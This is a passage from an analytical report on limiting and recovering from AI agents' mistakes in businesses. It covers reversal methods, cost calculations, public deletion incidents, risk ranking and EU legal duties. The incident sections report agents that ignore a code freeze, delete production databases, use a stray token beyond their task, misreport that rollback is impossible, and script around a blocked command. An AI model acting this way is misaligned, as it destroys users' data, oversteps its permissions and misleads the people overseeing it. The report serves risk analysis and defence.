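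For a single field, the company can prevent most of this damage by restoring the old value only if the field still contains what the agent wrote. If a clerk has already replaced Northgate's false account number with the right one, the field no longer matches and the clerk's correction stays. This worked in Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, but they made every change one after another, so the tests don't show whether it works when two people edit at the same moment.

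Larger repairs need a record of what happened after the mistake. In 2003, Brown and Patterson described "rewind, repair, replay", a method for email systems. Staff rewind the system to a point before the error, repair the cause, and then replay what users did afterwards. For Northgate, staff would restore the records from before the false change, block that change, and then repeat the clerk's address correction and everything else from that week.

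Replaying a week of work to fix one field is wasteful. Retro, a system from 2010 for repairing computers after a break-in, records which actions depended on which others, so it can undo an unwanted action and rerun only the legitimate later actions affected by it. The clerk's address correction did not depend on the bank details, so it would stay. The second payment did, so the agent would have to prepare it again with the right account. Whether the forecast needs rerunning depends on how detailed the record is. If the record shows only that the forecast used Northgate's data, the system reruns it. If the record shows that the forecast used the invoice amounts and not the account number, the system can leave it alone.

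Agents make replay harder because a model may produce a different decision from the same inputs. A company can avoid this by replaying the actions in its log instead of rerunning the model. The agent should make a new decision only where the repair has changed something the original decision relied on. The second payment to Northgate is one of those cases, and since the original decision was wrong, somebody should probably check the new one.

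The repair can also be incomplete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which deals with agents' own memory, argues that recovery has to cover everything derived from a bad entry, including summaries and other agents that used it. It adds that a company can measure completeness only against the derived items it has found. The same limit applies to vendor records. If an employee copied the false account number into a spreadsheet that isn't in the company's log, the company could repair every system in the log and still pay the fraudster next month.

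### What a field trial would have to measure

Researchers who study agents have paid little attention to any of this. The June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Ding and colleagues call the survey a scoped map, not a census, but many of their searches looked for work on rollback and related controls, so they probably did not miss a large body of it. The count does not show how many business actions can be reversed.

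The losses depend on which mistakes agents make and how much damage remains after staff try to undo them, so a more careful count of reversible tools would not settle the dispute either. A field trial would record every change an agent makes in a live business, along with the class the company assigned to it beforehand. When a change turned out to be wrong, staff would record how long the mistake went unnoticed, whether the reversal worked, how many hours the reversal took, what loss remained and whether any valid later work was lost. If the worst case for a group of changes was mild enough, the company could also randomly assign each one to approval beforehand or checking afterwards, and compare the total costs.

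A simple calculation shows why the remaining loss matters most. Suppose a proportion *p* of the agent's changes are wrong, an approver would stop a proportion *c* of those, and each wrong change that goes through costs *L* after staff have done what they can to reverse it. Asking for approval saves an average of *p* × *c* × *L* per change, and is worthwhile if that exceeds the cost of asking. An approval that takes a clerk 33 seconds at $40 an hour costs about 37 cents. If *p* is 0.5% and *c* is 60%, approval is worthwhile once *L* is above roughly $120. A $6,000 payment to a fraudster is far above that threshold, while a wrong postal address that takes $20 of staff time to fix is below it. The calculation leaves out delays and the legitimate changes that an approver refuses, both of which would raise the threshold.

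Waghmare and Sufi propose similar live trials that would measure completed tasks, requests for approval and harm. They also propose testing recovery while other people are changing the same records. Such a trial would have to be large. If 1 change in 200 is wrong, observing 100 mistakes takes about 20,000 changes. An agent making ten changes each working day would need eight years to make that many, so companies would have to pool their results. Even if none of those 100 mistakes left a serious loss, the true proportion of mistakes that do could still be as high as 3%.

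The trial should also report attacks separately from ordinary mistakes. An agent that errs at random will mostly make common, minor errors, so a high proportion of reversible actions is reassuring. But an attacker who has taken control of the agent will choose an action that can't be undone, such as a payment or a disclosure, and being able to undo the agent's other actions won't help the company.

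## Whether preventive limits hold in practice

Until somebody runs such a trial, the evidence about real losses comes from incidents that became public. People who favour access limits see them as cases where a company left out a limit that would have worked. People who put recovery first reply that companies leave out limits so often that recovery has to be a main defence, however effective those limits would have been. Three deletions are good tests of both readings because the people involved described them in detail and no attacker took part.

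### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app by telling Replit's coding agent what he wanted. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. After some queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

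The agent's ordinary access was enough, so it did not need to find a credential. Lemkin had not realised that the app used a single database for development and live data. The freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent violated the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze.

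The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, but in his own post of 19 July he credits the rollback. Replit had already stated in its documentation, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback covers database changes.

Lemkin had posted about the deletion on 18 July, so recovery took roughly a day, and it would probably have been quicker if he had not believed the agent. None of these accounts mentions a permanent loss of records. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and promised to separate development from live data. According to Replit's current documentation, every published app gets its own production database.

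### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He manages its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written definitions. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), describes a longer chain of decisions. He was using Claude Code to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

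Grigorev's state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the agent was already making changes while he was reading the plan, because he had turned off its permission prompts. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. He then copied over the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, which added the live course platform to Terraform's list of resources to manage. When the agent suggested running "destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one by one, Grigorev agreed, unaware that the list had changed.

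The agent used Grigorev's own cloud access, which did not separate the new site from the live platform. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, because Amazon removes them along with the database. Grigorev was unaware of this, although he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's engineers found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account, and they restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Grigorev says everything came back and does not mention any missing submissions, but Amazon took the nightly snapshots at 2 a.m., so the latest one would have lacked up to 21 hours of them.

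Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent. He now keeps backups outside Terraform, and every night he restores one into a new database and queries it. He has also turned on deletion protection and runs Terraform's commands himself. He still uses a single cloud account because separate ones seemed excessive for one person.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. According to Crane, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions throughout the account. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own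 reasons is weak evidence.

Crane wrote his post while waiting for an answer from Railway, the host. Railway's later account differs from his on most of the important points.

| | Crane's post | Railway's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | Every token had full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | In the same volume, and gone with it | Railway also kept copies off site, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |
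| Data recovered | A copy three months old | All of it |
| Speed | No answer after more than 30 hours | 30 minutes from the time the two chief executives made contact |

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the token differ less than they appear to. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's narrower tokens restrict which projects and environments a token can reach, while Crane wanted to restrict what it could do there. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its services, presumably including live ones. A token limited to the production environment would have been enough for that, but it could probably still have deleted the production database. Railway did offer finer permissions, but for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

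The later evidence about the backups favours Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full", and Crane himself confirmed the recovery. But Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone. Railway's statements mention both the customer's backups and its own disaster copies, and do not make clear which it used.

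The recovery times of 30 minutes and 30 hours are both accurate, but they measure different things. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both chief executives saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane says he had contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply. Most of the delay therefore came from reaching somebody who could act. Many reports say the outage lasted 30 hours, but that is how long Crane had waited for a definite answer when he wrote his post. By then he had loaded the old copy, and his customers were working with large gaps in their data.

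The dates conflict as well. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway's 23 April announcement. That makes it 24 April, the date also given on AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib dates Crane's message about the recovery to Sunday 26 April and Tom's Hardware dates it to 27 April, perhaps because of time zones. In either case, PocketOS waited two to three days for its full data.

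PocketOS therefore seems to have lost no data permanently. But that Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental vehicles and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new PocketOS customers were still paying but had no account in the restored database.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by bypassing the routes Railway had designed, and it could do so again if it found another powerful token.

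### Stolen tokens, and a flaw that researchers found first

The largest case with an attacker involved an AI product, but the attackers did not have to deceive a model. Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, connects to its customers' Salesforce databases with OAuth tokens. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2025), attackers had access to Salesloft's code repositories from March to June 2025, and in August they entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. MWE's legal summary, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that Salesloft confirmed the access to its repositories.

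The attackers used the tokens to copy customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect the two products, but did not mention the stolen tokens. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August and said the attackers had not used any flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

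Okta, which sells identity software, was a Drift customer and a target. The attackers tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce database and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits a rule that accepted the token only from approved network addresses. Okta has an interest in this account, but it also found the failed attempts in its logs, which makes this a rare public example of a preventive limit shown to have stopped a real attack. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company also escaped harm later that year, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight.

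Many companies do not use this rule. According to CyberScoop, setting it up is manual and often laborious, and needs every supplier's cooperation. Other companies miss simpler precautions. SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, was breached, and the security vendor Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended.

Security researchers discovered and reported EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Microsoft says it fixed the flaw before any customer was harmed. A demonstrated flaw like this shows that an attack route exists, but not how often attackers would use it or whether a particular company's other limits would have stopped them. The theft of Drift's tokens, by contrast, shows what attackers took from companies with many different configurations.

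In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing or training also reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

### Which control would have mattered

| Case | Would have stopped the act | Would have limited the harm | Made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A live database outside the agent's reach | Checking the documentation instead of trusting the agent about rollback | Replit's rollback |
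| DataTalks.Club | A separate Terraform project for the new site | Deletion protection on the database | A snapshot that only Amazon could see |
| PocketOS | A token that could only manage domains | The 48-hour delay the dashboard already had | Copies that Railway still held |
| Drift | Accepting tokens only from approved addresses | Narrower permissions, and revoking old tokens | Nothing, because the attackers kept the data |
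| EchoLeak | Keeping strangers' email away from an assistant that can read private files | Blocking the routes by which data could leave | No known loss to recover from |

In every row of the table, a familiar kind of limit would have stopped the act, which supports the case for access limits. But almost any incident looks preventable once its cause is known. A fairer test is whether the company could reasonably have applied the limit beforehand, and the answer varies. Grigorev could have done so at very little cost, and Drift's customers could have with considerable work. Lemkin was using a product that did not yet separate the two databases, and Crane would have needed a kind of token that Railway apparently did not offer for that job.

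None of the three deletions clearly involved an agent breaking through an enforced limit that covered what it did. Lemkin's freeze, Grigorev's warning about production and the safety rules in Crane's project were all instructions to a model. The limits in code were either missing or, like the delay on Railway's dashboard, covered only one route.

Enforced limits do sometimes fail, though the evidence in these accounts is second-hand. Crane reports that in December 2025 someone at Cursor, which makes the coding tool that PocketOS used, acknowledged a critical bug in how it enforced Plan Mode. Cursor markets that mode as limiting an agent to read-only work until the user approves. In the reported case, an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which a user had blocked an agent from running a deletion command, and the agent wrote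 a script that deleted the files another way. He concludes that blocking particular commands is a much weaker protection than giving the agent no access to production.

The three successful restorations also support the recovery view less than they appear to. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the action that deleted the data also removed every recent backup the customer could see. Each company recovered its data from a copy held by its provider, which neither had planned to rely on. Lemkin restored his data with an ordinary feature, but the agent had first told him it would not work. A company that puts recovery first still depends on one access limit to keep its agents away from the backup copies.

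Recovery was slow as well. The car-rental firm in the earlier example could tolerate about two hours without its system. Replit's user and DataTalks.Club took about a day to recover, and PocketOS took at least two days to recover its full data.

### How often companies leave limits out

These cases would be unlucky exceptions if most companies already restricted their agents properly. Surveys could help establish whether they do, but the results depend heavily on who asks and how. Veeam's vendor survey, for example, recorded how prepared companies felt. Grigorev might well have called himself prepared on the morning of 26 February, because he had nightly snapshots and taught the tool he was using.

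Records of what people do are better evidence. Anthropic, for example, has counted the Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, which is how Grigorev was working. But that count covers one safeguard in one product, and some of those sessions may have run where the agent could do no damage.

To settle how common missing limits are, a survey would need to ask for facts that somebody can check:

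- **Inventory:** how many agents the company has on its list, and how many more a search of its credentials found.
- **Permissions:** how many of those credentials can delete data, move money or send information outside, and how many agents needed that power in the past month.
- **Restoration:** when staff last restored each important system from a copy that no agent could reach, how long it took, and whether they checked the contents.

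### What public incidents cannot show

Publicised failures do not show how often preventive limits fail, because nobody knows how many attempts the limits stopped or how many failures went unreported. Suppose AI agents attempt 1,000 destructive actions. If limits stop 99% of them and half of the ten failures reach the news, the public reads five stories. The public also reads five stories if limits stop only 50% and one in 100 of the 500 failures reaches the news.

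Public cases make preventive limits look less effective than they are, because companies have little reason to publish the attempts those limits blocked. When an agent tries to delete a volume and is denied permission, the attempt usually leaves only a log entry that nobody reads. Okta did publish a blocked attempt, because other customers of the same supplier had lost data and it could show that its own limits had worked.

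The three deletions may make recovery look better than it is. People are more willing to describe a disaster that ended well, and publicity can help with recovery. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and the head of Railway became personally involved. A customer with few followers might have waited longer. Grigorev paid to reach an engineer. Even if the three cases were a random sample, three recoveries out of three would be consistent with a true recovery rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

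Early reports also stay in the record after the facts have changed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The Cybersecurity News article reproduced in the AI Incident Database mentions only the three-month-old backup. Anyone counting losses from these two records would wrongly conclude that PocketOS never recovered its data.

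### Reports that would settle the dispute

A useful incident report would identify the credential the agent used and how the agent got it. It would also list each control that should have stopped the action, and whether that control was missing, set up wrongly, avoided by another route, or in force but defeated. If most serious losses fell into the first three groups, supporters of access limits would be right that limits work when companies apply them, but would still have to show that companies can apply them reliably. If many losses fell into the last group, companies would have to plan for limits to fail even after careful work.

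The report should say when the damage began, when somebody noticed it, when basic service returned and when the full data returned. It should also say what was permanently lost and whether the agent could reach the backups. PocketOS's story changed completely within about three days, so whoever collects the reports should ask again after a month.

The reports also need to cover blocked attempts and uneventful work, or they will have the same gap as the news. Companies could report how many consequential actions their agents tried and how many each control refused. Most refused actions would be harmless errors, so someone would have to examine a random sample to estimate how many would have caused a loss. Companies would probably share these figures only if the collector kept their names private.

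Cloud providers could produce part of this evidence much sooner. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, whether the request came from its dashboard or from a program. It could publish how many deletions customers reverse in that time, how many they ask about afterward, and what kind of token each request used. Railway cannot always tell an agent from an ordinary script, because both may use the same token. But the figures would include mistakes that were never publicized, and they would show how often a deletion got past every limit and the customer wanted the data back.

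## How much protection each system warrants, and who must provide it

Companies have to decide what to spend on protection before anyone has collected those figures. Protecting every system an agent can reach may cost more than the agent is worth. But if a company protects only the systems that staff deliberately connected to the agent, the agent can still reach others indirectly, for example with a token like the one the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

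The accounts-payable company faces both problems. If its agent cuts the clerk's work on each invoice from six minutes to a minute and a half, the company saves about $22,500 a year, assuming 30 invoices a day, 250 working days and a wage of $40 an hour. If limits, monitoring and a tested backup cost $5,000 a year for each system, protecting all 11 systems the agent can reach with the stray migration token would cost $55,000 a year. Protecting only the five it reaches directly would cost $25,000, but the agent could still use the token to reach the other six.

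This comparison attributes too much of the cost to the agent. Payroll and the backup store need protection from thieves and careless staff anyway, so only the extra cost of protecting them from the agent should count. The company can also close a route instead of protecting every system it leads to. Revoking the migration token takes perhaps an hour and removes six systems from the agent's reach. But the company can close only the routes it has found, so its most important systems need their own protection as well.

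CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, told NIST that requiring a person to approve every action would undermine the efficiency agents are meant to provide. It favors requiring approval only for consequential actions, such as financial transfers and system changes. Many of its members sell AI products, but the evidence on approval fatigue also supports limiting approvals this way.

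### A strategy in six steps

A company can put its effort where the possible damage is greatest by working in this order:

1. List every agent, including pilots, with a named owner, its purpose and what it can reach.
2. Rank each system by the worst effect an agent could complete there and how far staff could reverse it.
3. Set limits and approvals for each rank.
4. Restore the most important systems from protected copies, and time the work.
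5. Rehearse an incident, from the first alert to the return of normal service.
6. Widen an agent's access only when evidence supports it, and rank the systems again after any significant change.

Three ranks are probably enough for most companies.

| Rank | Worst effect an agent could complete | Limits and approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Nobody can reverse it, or the loss could close the business | The system refuses the action, or a person checks it against facts the agent cannot change | A copy no agent can reach, with a test restore every quarter |
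| Medium | Staff can reverse it, at a noticeable cost | Task-scoped credentials and a cap on the total, with staff checking a sample afterwards | A protected copy, with a test restore every year |
| Low | Staff can restore the previous state exactly, or nothing changes | Access to this system only | Ordinary backups |

The ranking also has to account for indirect routes, so a system that contains a credential should rank as high as whatever that credential opens. The accounts-payable company's invoice folder, which looks unimportant, ranks as high as the bank while it contains the migration token. Once the company revokes the token, the folder's rank depends only on the invoices. This rule lets the company find the dangerous routes without buying the same protection for every folder.

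OpenAI ends its enterprise guide with a checklist of seven first actions for chief information security officers. It includes many of the same measures: an inventory with owners, priorities based on potential impact, authority limited to the task, a checkpoint before expansion, realistic tests, reviews after changes and a plan for intervention. OpenAI's advice on testing is stronger, because it recommends that companies put malicious instructions in retrieved documents and check that the controls prevent harm. OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent changes records, which is stricter than checking a sample afterwards.

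The six steps rank systems, whereas the checklist assesses one deployment at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of three agents with modest permissions that all write to the same customer database. The checklist also covers how hard an agent's effects are to reverse, but none of its seven items includes restoring a backup. The guide calls for a recovery path at each boundary elsewhere, so the omission is easy to fix.

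### Expected loss, and why the worst effect comes first

In principle, a company could set its priorities by calculating the expected loss from each kind of incident:

> expected yearly loss = probability of the incident in a year × (unrecoverable loss + downtime cost)

Unrecoverable loss is the loss that remains after staff have recovered all they can, such as stolen money or records that nobody can rebuild. Downtime cost is the number of hours without the system multiplied by the cost per hour. If staff spend a lot of time on repairs, the company should add their wages.

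Suppose an agent could delete a firm's customer database and every backup. Rebuilding the service would take 72 hours at $3,000 an hour, and the firm would permanently lose records worth $150,000, for a total loss of $366,000. A separate backup that costs $8,000 a year would cut the outage to eight hours and the value of the lost records to $6,000, reducing the total to $30,000. The backup would save $336,000 if the deletion happened.

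Whether to buy the backup seems to depend on the probability of such a deletion. The backup would save an average of $1,680 a year if the annual chance is 0.5% and $16,800 if it is 5%, so it is worth $8,000 only in the second case. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer, because public incidents do not establish a rate and a model's measured resistance to prompt injection varies greatly with the setting and the attacker.

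A company can estimate the worst effect much more reliably. It can check permissions and payment caps, count the records in a database and time a restoration. The worst case also deserves extra weight because an attacker would choose it, and because the business may not survive a single occurrence.

The company can take probability into account by dividing the yearly cost of a control by the loss it would prevent. For the backup, $8,000 divided by $336,000 is about 2.4%, so the backup pays for itself if the yearly chance of deletion is higher than that. Managers who cannot choose between estimates of 0.5% and 5% may still be able to judge whether 2.4% is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility. Likelihood is particularly useful when two systems have similar worst effects.

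Ranking systems by the worst effect can also miss small losses that happen often. If an agent makes 2,500 changes a year, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to repair, the company loses $250 a year. At 250,000 changes a year, the same error rate costs $25,000. Companies should therefore check the total cost of routine errors for their busiest agents, even on low-ranked systems.

### Three agents in one firm

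Suppose the accounts-payable company has 200 staff and has already revoked the migration token. It runs two other agents. One searches the shared drive to answer employees' questions, and its index mistakenly includes a payroll folder. The other, a coding agent, proposes changes to the company's ordering software, and developers review those changes before merging them. A developer has left a password in the coding agent's workspace, and that password opens the customer database and its backups.

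The figures are illustrative, and each row gives the worst effect the company has found.

| Agent | Worst effect it can complete | Unrecoverable loss | Downtime cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Deletes the customer database and its backups | $150,000 | $216,000 | $366,000 |
| Accounts payable | Sends the largest supplier's payments to a fraudster for a month | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
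| Document search | Shows payroll files to the wrong staff | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The clerk's approval does not rule out the payment fraud, because the agent can still change the phone number used to check new bank details.

Many managers would start with accounts payable because that agent handles money. The ranking puts the coding agent first because of one forgotten password.

| Order | Spending | Cost in the first year | Loss it would prevent | Yearly probability at which it pays |
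|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the password from the coding agent's workspace and replace it | $500 | $366,000 | 0.14% |
| 2 | Keep a separate backup of the customer database and test it | $8,000 | $336,000 | 2.4% |
| 3 | Block the agent from changing bank details and the number used to check them | $2,000 | $60,000 | 3.3% |
| 4 | Remove payroll from the search index and apply each employee's own permissions | $1,000 | $40,000 | 2.5% |

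The last column assumes that each measure works perfectly and that none of the others is in place yet. Removing the password makes the deletion less likely, so it also makes the backup less valuable. The backup still comes second because the company cannot be sure it has found every credential that opens the database, and the deletion is the only one of the three losses that might close the firm. The measures for bank details and payroll don't need to wait, because finance staff can change the rule on bank details while engineers set up the backup account.

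Better information could change the order. If fraudulent requests to change bank details arrive every month, the company has good reason to move the measure against them ahead of the backup.

Better filters against prompt injection would come after the four measures. Suppose a filter for all three agents costs $12,000 a year. With those measures in place, the largest known loss is from a deletion, which would still cost $30,000 with a good backup. To pay for itself on that loss alone, the filter would have to lower the yearly chance of a deletion by 40 percentage points. It would also prevent some smaller losses, but the company should probably first see what its existing controls miss.

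### Rehearsing an incident

A restore test shows whether a backup works, while a rehearsal also shows whether staff can find the agent's owner, cut off the agent's access and reach the host at the weekend. OpenAI divides incident response into four stages (stop, contain, recover and learn) and advises companies to hold drills before giving agents broad autonomy.

The company could rehearse the deletion of its customer database on a copy:

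- **Stop:** staff end the coding agent's task and prevent it from obtaining new credentials.
- **Contain:** they revoke the password, look for other agents and scripts that use it, and check whether any data left the company.
- **Recover:** they load the separate backup into an isolated system and compare its orders with the payment records.
- **Learn:** they find out why the password was in the workspace, fix the cause and update the plan.

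An observer should record how long each stage takes and who is unavailable. A restore test would not have revealed the trouble PocketOS had reaching its host. The exercise would cost about $960 if six people each spent four hours on it at $40 an hour.

Companies should make some decisions before the exercise. OpenAI wants each production deployment to have a document that names the responders, explains how to stop unsafe work and sets the conditions for resuming it. Without those conditions, a manager under pressure may restart the agent before anyone has fixed the original problem. OpenAI also limits automated responses to containment actions that staff approved in advance, and leaves serious or ambiguous incidents to people. For example, software might suspend an agent that starts deleting tables, but a person should decide whether to roll back the whole database.

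### How the duties divide

Three businesses may share responsibility for an incident: the company that deployed the agent, the supplier of the agent or its model, and the host that runs the affected system. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, but it divides the practical duties by who runs the agent. The first five rows below follow its guide, and the last three extend the division to the host.

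| Duty | When the company runs the agent | When a supplier's platform runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agent and secure the software around it | Company | Supplier |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Supplier, for credentials its platform holds |
| Secure the model service | Supplier | Supplier |
| Decide what the agent may reach and who may use it | Company | Company |
| Decide which actions need approval | Company | Company |
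| Offer and enforce limits in the affected system | Host | Host |
| Choose those limits and check that they work | Company | Company |
| Keep a separate backup and test it | Company | Company |

A company that runs the affected system itself also has the host's duties. Mixed arrangements are common. For example, a supplier may run the agent while the company runs the connector to its own accounting system. OpenAI treats that connector as the company's responsibility, even though the request came from outside.

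OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from a division of duties that leaves so many with the customer. Still, only the customer knows that its invoice-matching agent should not renew contracts. The supplier and the host know things the customer cannot discover, such as how the platform separates customers or whether deleting a volume also deletes its backups. CCIA says downstream users need clear documentation of a model's safety boundaries, but warns that public disclosures could help attackers. A supplier could give customers the details under a confidentiality agreement.

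The company should resolve gaps in protection before it signs a contract. It can ask the supplier whether new tool permissions will be off by default, which logs the company will receive and how to suspend the agent at night. It can ask the host whether a token can allow changes but not deletions, and how quickly an engineer will answer an emergency call. If the host cannot restrict deletions, the company should rank that system as needing high protection and keep its own copy of the data elsewhere.

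### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport and health, mostly those of medium size or larger. National laws put it into effect, so details vary by country. The directive requires organisations to manage risks to the systems they use, whatever the source (EUR-Lex, 2022). The minimum measures include access control, incident handling, backup management, disaster recovery and the security of direct suppliers. Managers must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable if their organisation breaches the requirements.

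The articles on these duties do not mention AI agents, but they cover the systems an agent can damage. They allow protection to differ between systems, since measures should be proportionate to the organisation's size and exposure and to the likelihood and severity of incidents, taking cost into account. If a company ranks its systems by the worst effect a completed agent action could have, the ranking would help it explain its choices to a regulator, but would not prove compliance.

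NIS2 also sets deadlines for reporting a significant incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. If an agent causes such an incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering it and a fuller notification within 72 hours, even over a weekend. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, so an agent's accidental errors can also be reportable. Companies should practise writing the early warning during the rehearsal, because they may have to send it before they understand what happened.

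Financial firms have more detailed duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), also on EUR-Lex. Several of them match the strategy closely:

- Firms must map their important systems and the links between them.
- They must limit access to what approved activities require.
- They must test their recovery plans at least once a year.
- When they restore backups using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original.
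- After a recovery, they must check that data is consistent, including data they rebuilt from outside parties.

DORA also requires most firms to assess their legacy systems for risk every year, and these would include an accounting package whose only key gives access to everything. Some small firms are exempt from the detailed rules but still need backups and regular tests. A firm may pay another business to submit its incident reports, but the firm remains fully responsible for them.

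DORA requires an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report on each major incident, and separate technical rules set the deadlines. The compliance guide *incident reporting* lists deadlines of four hours for a major incident under DORA and 72 hours for a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A bank whose agent leaked customer records might have to report the leak under both laws.

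The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for such reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal was still pending in May 2026. Comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) cite a paper, supported by six member states including Germany and France, that calls the entry point an inadequate solution to differing rules. The six would rather harmonise the reporting rules and give companies one place to get information about them. A single form would save companies work after an incident but would not reduce what they spend on preventing one.

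### What to ask an insurer

Insurers' requirements for agents are harder to establish than the legal ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect insurers to adopt NIST's standards, but this forecast is not evidence of what insurers require today. A company should not assume that its existing policy covers an agent's mistakes.

The company can ask its insurer for written answers on specific cases, such as whether the policy would pay if an agent deleted the customer database without any attacker involved, or if the clerk approved a fraudulent transfer. It can also ask whether the policy covers lost income from the first hour or only after a waiting period, and whether it requires proof of a recent restore test. The answers affect the ranking because the company must be able to bear any loss that the policy excludes.

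### What small firms can afford

Small firms object that security standards assume resources they do not have. The app developers' association ACT (2026) told NIST in a filing that the main obstacles for small firms are uncertainty, fragmented rules and high fixed costs, rather than unwillingness to manage risk.

Fixed costs are a problem for small firms because they are spread over fewer employees. The four measures for the 200-person firm cost $11,500, or $57.50 per employee. A ten-person firm that needed the same measures at the same price would pay $1,150 per employee. The small firm probably has fewer systems and less to lose, but setting up a separate backup account takes much the same work for ten employees as for 200.

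The evidence in ACT's filing is a Reuters report that the cost of the US defence department's cyber security certification led some small suppliers to reconsider staying in the industry or to leave it. This supports the general concern, but the filing gives no figures for the cost of securing agents.

ACT wants expectations to rise with an agent's authority, so that most developers can follow a basic set of practices and only riskier deployments need more. It does not ask for small firms to be exempt. It proposes judging an agent by a few facts, such as what outside actions it can take, which privileges and data it has, and who oversees its consequential actions. A small firm could establish these facts in an afternoon, but it would still need strong controls if its agent can release payments.

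Safer defaults from suppliers would reduce the burden much further. If a host with 10,000 customers spends $200,000 on delaying deletions, the cost is $20 per customer. Separate safeguards at $2,000 per customer would cost $20 million in total, and many customers would never set one up. Railway's 48-hour delay and Replit's separate live databases now protect customers who have never considered the danger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and escalate by default in uncertain situations, which would also help firms without security staff.

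ACT supports the principle behind this reply, stating in its AI policy that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have appropriate incentives to do so. But its members build software, so some of the small firms that would benefit from safer defaults would also have to provide them. A five-person company that sells an invoicing app cannot spread the cost over 10,000 customers.

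Defaults also cannot cover everything. A host can delay every deletion, but it does not know which bank account belongs to Harrow Paper or which folder should never appear in an employee's search results. Small firms would still have to specify these things themselves, and could reduce the work by giving the agent access to fewer systems.

### The cost and loss data that would settle the dispute

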